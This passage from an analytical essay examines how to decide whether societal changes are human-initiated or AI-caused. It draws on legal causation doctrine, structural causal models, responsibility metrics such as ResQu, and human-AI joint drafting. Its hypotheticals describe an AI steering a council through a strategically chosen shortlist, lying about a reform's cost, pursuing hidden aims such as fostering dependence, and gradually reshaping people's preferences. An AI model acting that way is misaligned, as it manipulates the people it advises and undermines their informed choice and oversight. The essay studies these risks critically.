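However, the acts affect people's options differently. If an AI invents selection by lot and the council adopts it, the reform depends on the AI, but the council could still have picked any older idea. A shortlist removes options, while a recommendation leaves the agenda unchanged and can be rejected by the members. A change in W is harder to resist because the members will use their new wants to judge everything else, including the AI's next piece of advice.

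One sentence can do several of these things at once. An AI that writes "selection by lot would reduce corruption, which matters more than experience in office" makes a claim about a reform and also tries to change how the members weigh reducing corruption against experience in office.

### Three reforms out of twenty

Suppose citizens have proposed twenty reforms and the council asks an AI to shortlist three. The AI lists selection by lot, term limits and a second chamber. The council debates all three freely and adopts selection by lot.

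The council chose among three proposals. It could have adopted term limits but preferred not to, so that part of the outcome is its doing. A citizens' veto over new laws never came up because the AI had left it out. The AI caused the absence of that proposal and the sixteen others it dropped from the original twenty.

That absence may or may not have changed the result. Suppose the AI had instead passed on all twenty proposals. The shortlist is a cause of the reform if the council would then have chosen the citizens' veto, but it is not a but-for cause if the council would still have chosen selection by lot. To find out, we would have to know how the members would have ranked reforms they never discussed. If the AI had drawn the three at random, the council's favourite would have had only a 15% chance of being among them, so the shortlist would have changed the result 85% of the time. An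 AI that predicted the members' tastes well would rarely change the result.

Courts face the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* discusses a case in which a crewman fell from a tug that carried no life preserver and drowned. Even if the boat had carried one, someone would have had to think of it and throw it soon enough and far enough. When such things cannot be proved, some courts in effect ask instead whether the defendant's act was necessary for the harm to be as likely as it was. By a similar test, the AI's shortlist took away the chance that the citizens' veto would be adopted, whether or not the council would have picked it. This test suits the aim of keeping humanity's options open, since an option can be worth having even if people would not have taken it this time.

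An AI that knows how the council members rank all twenty reforms has much more control than their free debate suggests. It can get a reform adopted by listing it with two others that the members like less. This works for every reform except the bottom two, so the AI could lead the council to any of eighteen outcomes without lying.

We can expose this kind of steering by changing W in the model. Suppose the members were equally likely to rank the twenty reforms in any order. If the AI always offered the same three reforms, including selection by lot, selection by lot would win one time in three. If the AI instead chose the other two to make selection by lot win, it would succeed nine times in ten. The members would choose freely each time, but what they wanted would hardly affect the result. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition can hide this steering because it lets us hold the shortlist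 fixed, and the result then still depends on what the members want.

### When a human choice breaks the chain

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose work the NESS test builds on, counted only voluntary human acts and abnormal natural events as causes. They treated the other conditions that an effect depends on as background. If a free, deliberate and informed human act comes between an earlier act and the outcome, the earlier act becomes background too. Lawyers call the later act a *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "new intervening act".

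Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, repeats an example from Hart and Honoré. Someone throws a lit cigarette into bracken, and just as the flames are dying, a second person deliberately pours petrol on them. The forest burns down, and they say the second person caused it. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, people would trace the fire back to the cigarette. Psychologists who tested versions of this story found that participants rated a person who fanned the flames as more of a cause than the wind. Summers also reports evidence that people expect an intervening act to be informed. At the time, nobody had tested whether they expect it to be free, and studies of whether the person must intend the outcome had conflicting results.

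Under the theory, a reform is human-initiated if a free and informed council votes for it, whatever advice the members heard. This rule respects the members' right to decide. It would also count reforms as human-initiated even if every council followed the same AI's advice, as long as the advice was accurate and the members could refuse it.

The legal doctrine is more likely to count an adviser as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several conditions for an intervening act, including that the later person act independently of any motive the defendant supplied. Advice often supplies motives. In the council of eleven, seven members voted for the plan only because of the AI's recommendation, so by this condition their votes don't break the causal chain. But the list also requires the later person to be seriously at fault, which suits crimes but not lawful reforms, so the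 doctrine applies to the council only by analogy.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in English criminal law, argues that the formula of a free, deliberate and informed act explains the decided cases badly. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, the House of Lords held that a drug user who injected himself had made a voluntary and informed decision, because the defendant had put no pressure on him. The article finds it strange to treat an addict craving a drug as a model of free choice. It prefers the view of the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought one person could cause another's voluntary act. Feinberg compared the earlier act to pulling a trigger. The second person's own character explains most of what follows if a slight pull is enough, but the resulting act belongs partly to the first person if it takes a very strong pull.

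By this standard, a council member who is persuaded by one paragraph was probably already inclined towards the plan, while a member who gives in after months of pressure has been moved mainly by the AI. The article makes an exception for someone who knowingly exploits another person's weakness, since the ease of persuading that person is then no excuse. This matters for AI advisers because an AI that knows a member well may need only one paragraph to persuade them.

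### Human choices as ordinary variables

A structural causal model gives human choices no special status. A vote has an equation like any other endogenous variable, and a free vote can have causes. Analysts therefore don't have to decide when a choice is free enough to break a causal chain, and the model still represents the AI's influence. However, the equation for a member's vote, Vᵢ = A, is the same whether the AI gave that member good reasons or lied.

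We can add the missing information with a variable T, equal to 1 if selection by lot would serve the members' aims and 0 if it would not. An accurate adviser recommends the plan only if it would serve those aims, so A = T. If we set T = 0, this adviser no longer recommends the plan, the seven persuadable members vote no, and the plan fails 4–7. A pure persuader argues for the plan whatever the facts are, so A = 1, and the plan still passes 11–0 when we set T = 0.

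Both advisers are but-for causes of the vote, but with the accurate adviser the vote also depends on whether the plan is good. The accurate adviser is a cause in much the same way as a thermometer. When a parent calls the doctor because of a thermometer reading, the call also depends on whether the child has a fever.

| What the AI did | Intervening-act view | Structural view | Does the vote respond to the facts? |
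|---|---|---|---|
| Gave accurate advice | The council's choice breaks the chain, unless the AI supplied the motive | The AI is a cause if the vote depended on its advice | Yes |
| Persuaded members who knew the facts | Same as for accurate advice | Same as for accurate advice | Not through the AI |
| Deceived the members | The choice was uninformed, so the chain holds | The AI is a cause if the vote depended on the deception | No, where the members relied on the lie |
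| Withheld options | The chain holds if the members didn't know what was missing | The AI is a cause if they would have picked a missing option | Only to facts about the listed options |

When an AI deceives, it helps to separate the lie from the rest of its advice. Some courts use a similar method for negligence. When a tree falls on a speeding train, they ask whether the speeding was necessary for the accident, rather than whether running the train was. Suppose an AI tells the council that selection by lot will cut the cost of government by 10%, knowing that the true figure is 5%. If the members would have adopted the plan at 5%, the recommendation may have caused the reform, but the lie did not. A developer would still have reason to correct the AI for lying.

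Withheld options raise the problem of omissions again. In tort and criminal law, failing to prevent a harm usually brings no liability unless, for example, the person has undertaken to help or created the danger. Stopping someone else from preventing a harm, such as by holding back a lifeguard, often brings liability. An AI that overlooks the citizens' veto while chatting about politics resembles a bystander. If it has agreed to the council's request to survey all the proposals, leaving one out is a failure to do what it undertook. An AI that deletes the veto from a list someone else compiled is more like the person holding back the lifeguard.

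The two views are closer than they look, because a structural model can at least partly represent Hart and Honoré's requirement that choices be informed and free. A choice is informed to the extent that it would have changed if the relevant facts had been different. It expresses what people want to the extent that it would have changed if they had wanted something else. Deception undermines the choice's dependence on the facts, and the steering AI's carefully chosen shortlist undermines its dependence on what people want. Neither test shows whether the members' wants were their own to begin with.

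### What the adviser was aiming at

Two AIs could give the council the same shortlist for different reasons. One lists the three reforms it considers best. The other wants the council to choose selection by lot, so it lists that with two weak alternatives. The variables take the same values in both cases, so a theory of actual causation based only on the AI's act and its effects will classify them the same way.

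Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner have a definition of intention that distinguishes the two AIs. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if securing it is part of why the agent prefers its act to the alternatives. To test this, we suppose that the outcome would happen whatever the agent did and ask whether the agent would still have reason to prefer the same act. If selection by lot were certain to win, the steering AI would no longer care which rivals it listed, but the other AI would still want the best three on the agenda. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues use a related definition of intention to define deception by an AI, which must cause a false belief intentionally rather than by mistake.

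A maxim of criminal law holds that intended consequences are never too remote for someone to be responsible for them, even when they come about in a way that nobody could have foreseen. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains why this can be fair. We normally excuse people for unforeseeable harm because it gave them no reason to act differently, but someone who is trying to bring about a prohibited harm already has a reason to stop. This justification applies only if the law forbids the outcome. Hoping for a lawful reform therefore doesn't in itself make an AI more responsible for it, unless some rule forbids AIs from steering societies towards outcomes they prefer.

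Such a rule would avoid the circularity of an instruction not to cause societal change. It concerns the AI's reasons, so in principle we can check whether an AI has broken it before we settle any question about causation. Checking would be difficult, though, because it requires evidence of how the AI would have acted in other circumstances.

An agent who intended an outcome and contributed to it may still not count as its cause if someone else later intervened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who lights the fuse of a bomb by a prison wall, knowing that it will kill a guard. The fuse goes out, and a stranger relights it because he enjoys explosions. Under the usual doctrine, the first man did not legally cause the guard's death. Similarly, if an AI promotes a constitution that everyone rejects, and a party finds the draft twenty years later and campaigns for it for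 its own reasons, the AI's original intention is a poor reason to call the change AI-caused.

A harder question is whether an adviser's hidden aim makes a choice uninformed. In the English case *Field*, a man who wanted another man dead encouraged him to drink a large quantity of whisky, which contributed to his death. The trial judge told the jury that they could treat giving the victim the drink as a cause unless he knew that it was meant to kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, comparing the victim to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that the false promise made the swim more dangerous than the swimmer believed, whereas the victim in *Field* knew exactly what whisky was. The article would instead base the verdict on the defendant's long campaign to undermine the victim's trust in his own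 mind.

This distinction applies to AI advice. Suppose an AI gives the council accurate reasons for choosing officials by lot but recommends it because inexperienced officials will rely on the AI more. If the AI will have no contact with those officials, its aim doesn't affect how the reform will work, and the members' choice is about as informed as if they had known the aim. If the AI will advise the officials and plans to exploit their inexperience, the members are like the swimmer, because the AI's aim changes what they are voting for.

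### Changing what people want

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that it is not enough for an AI to do what people intend, because the AI can reshape those intentions. They object to causal diagrams in which no arrows lead into human evaluation, because family, culture and biology shape people's goals, and a powerful AI would too. An AI rewarded for satisfying people might make their wants simpler and easier to satisfy, without seeking power or misunderstanding anyone. They also argue that people could keep feeling in control while this happened, because feeling in control is separate from being in control.

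An online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* illustrates the paper's argument with a simulation. Simulated people repeatedly choose among four actions that would all yield equal reward in the long run. The value of each action drifts at random, and an AI nudges the value of the action it suggests with 1/200 of the force of that drift. Over 10,000 steps, the people come to choose the same action nearly every time. They also receive much more reward than they would without the AI, so the loss of choice would count as an improvement on a measure of satisfaction.

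Such weak nudges can matter because they add up, while random steps partly cancel out. If a typical random step has size 1, 10,000 of them usually move a value by about √10,000 = 100. Over the same number of steps, nudges of 1/200 that always favour the same action add up to 10,000/200 = 50. After 40,000 steps, the two effects are about equal, at 200 each, and from then on the nudges have the larger effect.

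The simulation shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. The simulated people have no competing advisers and never get bored or suspicious. Researchers would need to measure how much AI advice influences real people.

One reply is that human advisers and schools also shape what people want. A reader made a broader version of this point in a comment on the summary, suggesting that modern cities, religion, mass media and even electoral democracy substantially reduce human agency. Outside influence on people's wants can't be enough to make a change not their own. Every voter had parents and teachers, so by that test no change would be human-initiated.

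An AI can influence far more voters than a teacher can. Voters learn from thousands of teachers who disagree with one another, so few votes would have changed if one of them had taught differently. If most citizens consult the same AI, a small difference in how it discusses elections could change many votes in the same direction. A structural model represents the AI as one variable with arrows to millions of people's wants, and the teachers as many variables with arrows to a few people's wants each. A national curriculum or a state broadcaster with no competitors can have the same structure as the AI, and we would have reason to worry about those too. But voters can change a curriculum by electing a different government, whereas an AI that shapes what they want may also affect whether they see anything to correct.

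Mitelut and colleagues propose evaluating people's agency separately from their satisfaction. Their measure adds up what each available goal contributes to a person's agency and penalizes an AI for actions that remove goals or make them less attainable. Another reader objected that people already value agency, so an AI that learned human values would learn to protect it. The reply was that human values are flexible, so an AI's influence could weaken the value people place on agency along with their other values. The proposed measure partly avoids the question of whether a want is authentic, because it counts how many goals remain open. But someone still has to decide which goals to count and how much each contributes.

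### How people judge humans and AIs

Courts often appeal to common sense when selecting a legal cause from the but-for causes. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how ordinary people in Britain and the United States make such selections when an AI is involved. Participants recruited online read a story in which hundreds of bank accounts lose money to a hacker. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much the human and the AI each caused the losses. They also rated blame, how foreseeable the losses were to each, and how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution.

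In the basic story, a user asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack accounts. In other versions, the user orders the hacking, or the AI comes up with both the goal and the method. In a further experiment, the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking.

| Who set the goal | Who chose hacking | Who did the hacking | Causal rating of the human | Causal rating of the AI |
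|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | AI | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| Human | AI | AI | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI | AI | AI | 48.0 | 78.1 |
| AI | AI | Human | 83.1 | 56.6 |
| AI | Human | Human | 92.2 | 25.3 |

The final row uses the figures in the paper's text. Its tables give slightly different figures, 92.7 for the human and 27.4 for the AI, but the conclusion is the same. Participants saw the AI as the main cause when a person set an innocent goal and the AI chose illegal means. When the roles were reversed, they attributed the outcome almost entirely to the person. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants gave the human the higher rating in either role.

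An AI that advises a council is at the start of the causal chain, like the AI in the last two rows, so people would probably regard the council as the main cause of a reform the AI suggested. They might still see the AI as a partial cause, whereas a strict version of the intervening-act rule would not. Participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 56.6 even when a human knowingly carried out its order to hack the bank. But ordering a bank theft is very different from recommending a lawful reform, and the experiments did not include advice, shortlists or votes.

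The ratings also reflect something other than dependence. When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses were about equally unlikely without the user and without the AI, yet they rated the user about 20 points higher as a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as having little autonomy. Summers describes another possibility, that people may sometimes decide whom to blame first and let that affect their judgment of causes. If so, judgments about what caused a reform could depend on whether people like it.

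Adding or splitting actors also changed the ratings. In the story where the AI chose the illegal means, adding a developer who had neglected safety tests lowered the user's causal rating from 50.9 to about 38, although the new story also said the user had left the AI unsupervised. Describing the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, lowered the user's rating to 25.0. Degrees of responsibility have a similar weakness, since splitting one AI into several instances changed the council members' scores.

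People's ordinary judgments about causation can show which verdicts the public is likely to accept and what a jury may think when a judge appeals to common sense. They can't establish whether a reform would have happened without an AI, which requires evidence about the reform, and they can't settle which influences a society should guard against. If people readily excuse an AI when humans carry out its ideas, a test based on their judgments will be least sensitive to influence through advice.

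### Suits over chatbot advice

American courts have begun to receive cases in which someone acted after long conversations with a chatbot. Carro and Lagnado cite two suits by the families of teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2024 and 2025. Each had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot and had told it about suicidal thoughts. Setzer's family sued Character.AI and Raine's sued OpenAI, the companies that made the chatbots. A court would ordinarily have to decide whether the company's conduct passes the but-for test, and also consider whether anything else broke the causal chain.

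A company might argue that suicide is the person's own act. On a strict reading of Hart and Honoré, that argument would succeed if the act was free, deliberate and informed. The families could reply that the suicide did not meet the usual conditions for an intervening act. The person must be a responsible agent, which may exclude someone very young, and must not have acted on a motive the defendant supplied. Courts also often ask whether the outcome was foreseeable. In *Wallace*, an English case about a man who sought euthanasia after an acid attack, the Court of Appeal said the jury should decide whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable at the time of the attack. The jury did not convict his attacker of murder.

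These suits are an imperfect guide to advice about constitutions. An adult council that deliberates for months has a much stronger claim to have made its own decision than a teenager in distress. The suits also target companies rather than chatbots, so a court can compare what happened with what would have happened if the company had built a safer product, without having to imagine that the chatbot stayed silent.

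## Decisions made jointly by people and AI

When an AI advises a council and the council then votes, we can at least examine the advice and the vote separately. In much work with AI, there is no single point where the AI hands its work over to people. Suppose a member of a constitutional commission writes a plan with an AI. She sends an outline, and the AI returns a draft with a forecast of how the council would vote on it. She changes two articles because of the forecast, and the AI revises the rest to fit. After thirty rounds, she approves the text.

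Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, discuss "mixed initiative" systems, in which the AI can also start an exchange, suggest which problem to tackle next or propose a solution. They consider the human share of responsibility for the output particularly hard to determine, because the system's suggestions can give the person new ideas.

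### Why two variables are not enough

During drafting, the member's and the AI's contributions influence each other, so an acyclic model needs a separate variable for each reply rather than one for each party's whole contribution. The labels "human" and "AI" are then less informative, because the member's tenth reply responds to nine drafts from the AI, each of which responded to her.

Who replies first can change how much of a joint decision is attributed to each side. Suppose the member and the AI only have to decide what percentage of public offices to fill by lot. The member starts at 20% and the AI at 80%, and they take turns moving halfway towards the other's latest figure. If the member replies first, she moves to 50%, the AI moves to 65%, she moves to 57.5%, and they eventually settle on 60%. If the AI replies first, they settle on 40%. Measured by how far the member moved towards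 the AI's opening figure, the AI's share of the result is two-thirds in the first case and one-third in the second, even though each side's opening figure and willingness to compromise were the same in both. The order of replies may depend only on how a company designed its software.

The but-for test doesn't divide the result between the member and the AI either. The member alone would have written 20% and the AI alone would have written 80%, so the figure they settled on depends on both.

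Treating the member and the AI as a single agent would prevent us from classifying the plan as human-initiated or AI-caused. Researchers have tried two other approaches. One measures how much outcomes still vary once we know what the AI did, and the other compares the human-AI team with people working alone.

### An entropy measure of the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, take the first approach. Their measure, ResQu, uses entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty. If an outcome Z takes each value z with probability p(z), its entropy in bits is

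H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, once we know Y. Let Y stand for everything the automated system did: the information it gathered, its analysis and the action it selected. The human share of responsibility is

H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

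The share is 0 if the system's variables completely determine the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of them.

Take a yes/no decision in which the AI recommends "yes" half the time, and suppose that the final choice matches its advice 90% of the time, whichever way it advises. The final choice is then also "yes" half the time, so H(Z) = 1. Once we know the advice, the remaining uncertainty is

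−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47,

so the human share is 0.47. If the final choice matches the advice 99% of the time, the share is only 0.08.

| How often the final choice matches the AI's advice | Human share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 0% | 0 |

A person who overrides one recommendation in ten has a share of nearly one half, so the share is not the fraction of decisions that the person changed. If the person always does the opposite of what the AI recommends, as in the last row, the AI's recommendation still completely determines the outcome.

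Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator makes the final decision on every shot. But if the system is much better than the operator at this classification, a rational operator will nearly always follow it, and the human share will be low. Douer and Meyer conclude that broad policies of keeping a human "in the loop" are misleading. A council with the formal right to reject every AI draft could be in the same position as the operator.

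They considered using the degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), but rejected it for this purpose because it applies to one known set of acts, while someone designing a system needs to know the average human contribution over many future cases.

### Random overriding and independent agreement

If an AI's recommendations are right 90% of the time, one official might study every case and override the AI exactly when it is wrong, while another rolls a ten-sided die for each case and overrides the AI whenever the die lands on 1. Both follow the AI's advice 90% of the time, so both get a ResQu score of 0.47. An official who ignored the AI and tossed a coin for every case would score 1. ResQu wrongly counts randomness as human contribution because it assumes that the combined system has no internal noise, and so attributes to the human all the uncertainty that remains once the AI's part is known.

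If we know the right answer in each case, we can correct for this by measuring how much of the remaining uncertainty disappears when we take that answer into account. This reduction shows how much the official's overrides depended on the facts. It is the whole 0.47 for the careful official and 0 for the one with the die. The correction works for medical diagnoses or factory inspections, where someone can eventually check the answer, but not for questions like whether a country should have chosen its officials by lot, where no one can.

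The measure can also give people low scores for decisions that the AI did not influence. Suppose a judge decides every case by herself and opens the AI's recommendation only afterwards. If the two agree 99% of the time, she scores 0.08, the same as a clerk who signs 99% of the recommendations unread. Douer and Meyer describe their measure as the *unique* human contribution, and the judge's decisions do contain little that the AI's recommendations do not. But if we used the score to sort changes, we would classify her decisions as the AI's even though it had no influence on them. Similarly, a council's score could fall to almost zero if an AI learned to predict its votes, even if nobody saw the predictions.

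We need an intervention to tell the judge from the clerk. If someone secretly reversed a few of the AI's recommendations, the clerk would sign most of the reversed ones, while the judge's decisions would stay the same. An agency could run this test on routine permits if it corrected the errors afterwards. Slipping false advice into a constitutional debate would be much harder to justify.

Using ResQu on constitutional decisions has practical problems too. The measure requires behaviour that stays stable over time and enough cases to estimate the probabilities, but a country may replace its constitution only once in a century. If an AI recommended every bill put before a council and the council passed them all, the outcome would have no entropy, so the human share would be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

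### Measures for a single event

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) use this case to ask whether people should always have to resign when they ignore a computer's warning and something goes wrong. For repeated past decisions, they apply the entropy ratio to the records. For a single event, they propose two other measures, one for the information behind the decision and one for the choice itself.

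The information measure compares three estimates of how likely each possible state of the world was:

- S, based only on the system's information
- O, based only on what the person observed
- C, based on both, combined in the best way.

The human share is D(C, S) / (D(C, S) + D(C, O)), where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the combined estimate C is the same as the system's estimate S, the person's observations added nothing and the share is 0. If S and O are the same, the share is 0.5. The judge who independently agreed with the AI would therefore get half the responsibility instead of almost none.

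In their worked example, a system warns of a rare signal that is present in 20% of cases. The probability of a signal is 72% given the warning alone, 1% given the person's own observation alone, and 8% given both. The combined estimate is at a distance of 0.58 from the system's and 0.16 from the person's, so the human share is 0.58/0.74, or about 79%. The person supplied most of the information even though the system was generally more accurate.

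The other measure scores how reasonable the person's choice was, given that information. It is e^U(chosen) / e^U(best), where U is an action's expected value. In the example, the person ignores the warning, the signal turns out to be real, and the person loses 20 points. Such a decision would turn out badly 8% of the time. But ignoring the warning had an expected value of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for acting on it, so the choice scores 1, the maximum. The two scores together show that the person contributed most to the decision and that the decision was entirely reasonable. A single number for responsibility would hide that difference.

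However, the score for reasonableness depends on the units used for the payoffs. Acting on the warning would have scored about 0.0000001, but it would score 0.20 if we divided all the payoffs by ten, which changes nothing about the decision. The information measure assumes that the person combined the evidence rationally, so someone who ignored all the evidence and guessed would also get 79%.

In joint drafting, the main difficulty is obtaining O, the estimate based only on what the person observed. By the thirtieth round, the commission member no longer has an opinion formed without the AI. She could write one down before the first round, which would give us O at the start, but it would not show what she would have come to think over the following weeks if she had worked alone.

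### Measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer's 2019 paper tests ResQu on people. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University acted as factory inspectors. They saw rectangles of different heights and had to reject those that seemed to come from a taller, "defective" group. The heights in the two groups overlapped, so nobody could always be right. The groups were harder to tell apart for half the students than for the other half. An automated classifier showed a red or green square with each rectangle. Each student used two classifiers, one that was right 69% of the time and one that was right 87%. They did 100 trials with each, and the second 50 counted towards their scores.

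Douer and Meyer compared the human share that ResQu predicts for someone who makes the best use of the classifier, the share calculated from what students did, and the students' own ratings of their contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's ability | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Lower | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
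| Higher | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Higher | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students felt less responsible when they had a better classifier, and their ratings closely followed their measured shares. The ratings seemed to depend more on how good the students thought the classifier was than on how much they had contributed, though.

The biggest gap between prediction and behaviour is in the second row. These students overestimated their own ability and overruled a classifier much better than they were. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the colour of the square. Much of their extra "responsibility" consisted of mistakes, so the flaw in ResQu that rewards a coin-tosser also appears in real behaviour. A government that set a minimum human share for its officials could encourage the same kind of mistake.

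In a further experiment, 30 students all got the harder rectangles and a good classifier. One version of the classifier was set to weight the two kinds of error as the students did. The other was tuned so heavily toward catching defects that it also flagged 65% of the good items. The students' measured share was 43% with the first version and 85% with the second, against predictions of 12% and 73%. People therefore took back control from a capable system when its priorities differed from theirs. That is encouraging, but the students got feedback after every trial and could quickly see what the classifier was doing. A council would have to wait years to find out that an AI's priorities differed from the council's.

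ResQu predicted behaviour fairly well in these experiments, but this doesn't show that it measures causation, since the predicted and measured shares use the same formula. The task also had right answers that didn't depend on what the students wanted, so a rational inspector should defer to a better classifier. Citizens, however, may reasonably accept a worse constitution if that lets them write more of it themselves.

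### How people judge a human–AI team

Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024), in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, studied how onlookers assign responsibility when a person and an AI take turns. Fifty participants watched 16 simulated car journeys in which the driver never reached work in time. The AI knew which roads had traffic jams, the human driver knew which roads were closed, and neither knew about accidents. At one point in each journey, the AI asked the human who should drive the rest of the way. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible the human and the AI each were for the failure.

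Their model bases the human's responsibility on how likely the human was to have made the other decision about who should drive, and how likely that decision was to have got them there on time. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings of the human at 0.83, compared with 0.38 for a simpler model that used only how long the human drove. For the AI, the simpler model did better, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.64 for a model based on what would have happened without the AI.

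On this evidence, people judge a human partner by what that person could have decided and an AI partner by how much of the work it did. If they judged a jointly written constitution the same way, they would hold the AI responsible in proportion to how much of the text it wrote, and would hold the commission responsible according to whether it should have handed the writing to the AI. They could then assign little responsibility to an AI that wrote only one sentence, even if that sentence changed the whole plan.

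The evidence is weak, though. Ratings of the AI didn't vary much between journeys. In pairs of journeys that differed only in whether the other decision would have worked, the human's rating was on average 6.5 points higher when that decision would have worked, but the 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.78. Driving time alone best predicted the ratings of 21 of the 50 participants, while the full model was best for only three. Control also changed hands at most once per journey, far less often than in thirty rounds of drafting.

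### Comparing the team with people alone

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, take the other approach and compare the joint system with one in which people work without AI. The decision to use the joint system is blameworthy to the extent that it makes a bad outcome more likely:

max{0, P(bad outcome | joint system) − P(bad outcome | people alone)}.

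They reduce this number if the joint system also saves time or money. For particular errors, they consider a system in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a human. An error is "inevitable" if people working alone would have made it too, and "avoidable" if they wouldn't have.

| Type of error | Did the AI flag the case? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable | Yes | The human who decided |
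| Inevitable | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Avoidable | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

They tried the rule on a set of chest X-rays, using a weak neural network as the AI and a stronger one in place of a human doctor. They report 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and the AI had flagged only two of the inevitable ones. The stand-in doctor is therefore responsible for two errors, and the AI and the designers for 156.

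By the but-for test, using the AI caused only the 73 avoidable errors. The rule also counts the 83 errors that the AI made without asking a human, although asking would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a responsible AI should always consider whether a human could help. This matches the verdict we wanted in case (b), where the AI published first instead of leaving the reform to the human commission.

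Assigning flagged, inevitable errors to the human is harder to defend. The doctor receives the most difficult cases, makes a mistake that doctors working alone would also have made, and takes all the responsibility for it. Douer and Meyer mention that people in this position have been called "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame when a system fails. The rule also creates a loophole, because an AI that flagged every case would never be responsible for an inevitable error. The overworked people reviewing its cases might start approving whatever it suggested.

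The table has no row for an avoidable error in a flagged case, which could happen if the human saw the AI's opinion and was misled by it. The rule assigns all avoidable errors to the AI and the designers, on the grounds that flagging could have prevented them, but that reason doesn't apply when the AI did flag the case. This gap is serious for joint drafting, because there we want to measure the AI's influence on the person.

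The comparison also needs a human-only system that someone can consult. With X-rays, a computer can run the stronger network on every image. But a country that has written its laws with AI for twenty years may have no commission that still works without it, and people would disagree about which laws were errors. Qi and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to future research.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

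In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge posted a four-page note and no paper. The proof was code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his machine checks of all 175,187 files finished without errors. The checks establish that the theorem is true, but not who deserves the credit. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

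Each measure would need different facts to divide the credit:

| Measure | What we would need to know |
|---|---|
| But-for test | Whether either would have found a proof without the other |
| Degree of responsibility | Which ideas the proof needed, and whether either had a substitute ready |
| ResQu | The results of many similar attempts, and what Claude contributed to each |
| Single-event information measure | What Alpöge would have believed at each decision without Claude, and what Claude's output alone supported |
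| Time in control | Who was directing the work at each stage |
| Comparison with people alone | Whether mathematicians would have proved it without AI, and when |

Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to work on the hypothesis, and Claude failed to prove it but produced a new partial result as a by-product. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work, while the people involved did little more than encourage it. Comparing that attempt with the one in November may offer some evidence for the but-for test, but it doesn't isolate the effect of Alpöge's guidance, because the model, the time available and the choice of approach may also have differed. If neither Alpöge nor Claude could have succeeded alone, both have a degree of responsibility of 1, and the Shapley value would give each of them half, regardless of who had more of the ideas.

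ResQu can't be applied to a single proof, and the other measures based on work done, such as lines of code written, are easy to distort. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Since more than 99% of the original lines were unnecessary, writing them can't have made the proof possible. One suggestion from Alpöge about which approach to try could have mattered more than millions of those lines.

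The comparison with people alone is the easiest to begin, since mathematicians had tried for 167 years without success. It supports giving credit to the partnership, but it doesn't show how to divide that credit between the people and the AI.

To calculate degrees of responsibility, someone would first have to understand the proof well enough to say which ideas it needed. That is also a joint effort, since Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. As of late November, the guide derived the hypothesis from a central inequality, which depended on thirteen assumptions that the guide stated without fully proving. Even a complete guide would explain only why the proof works. To learn who contributed which idea, historians would need the conversations between Alpöge and Claude. A commission that drafts a constitution with an AI would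 need to save its conversations for the same reason.

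## Evidence about change across a whole society

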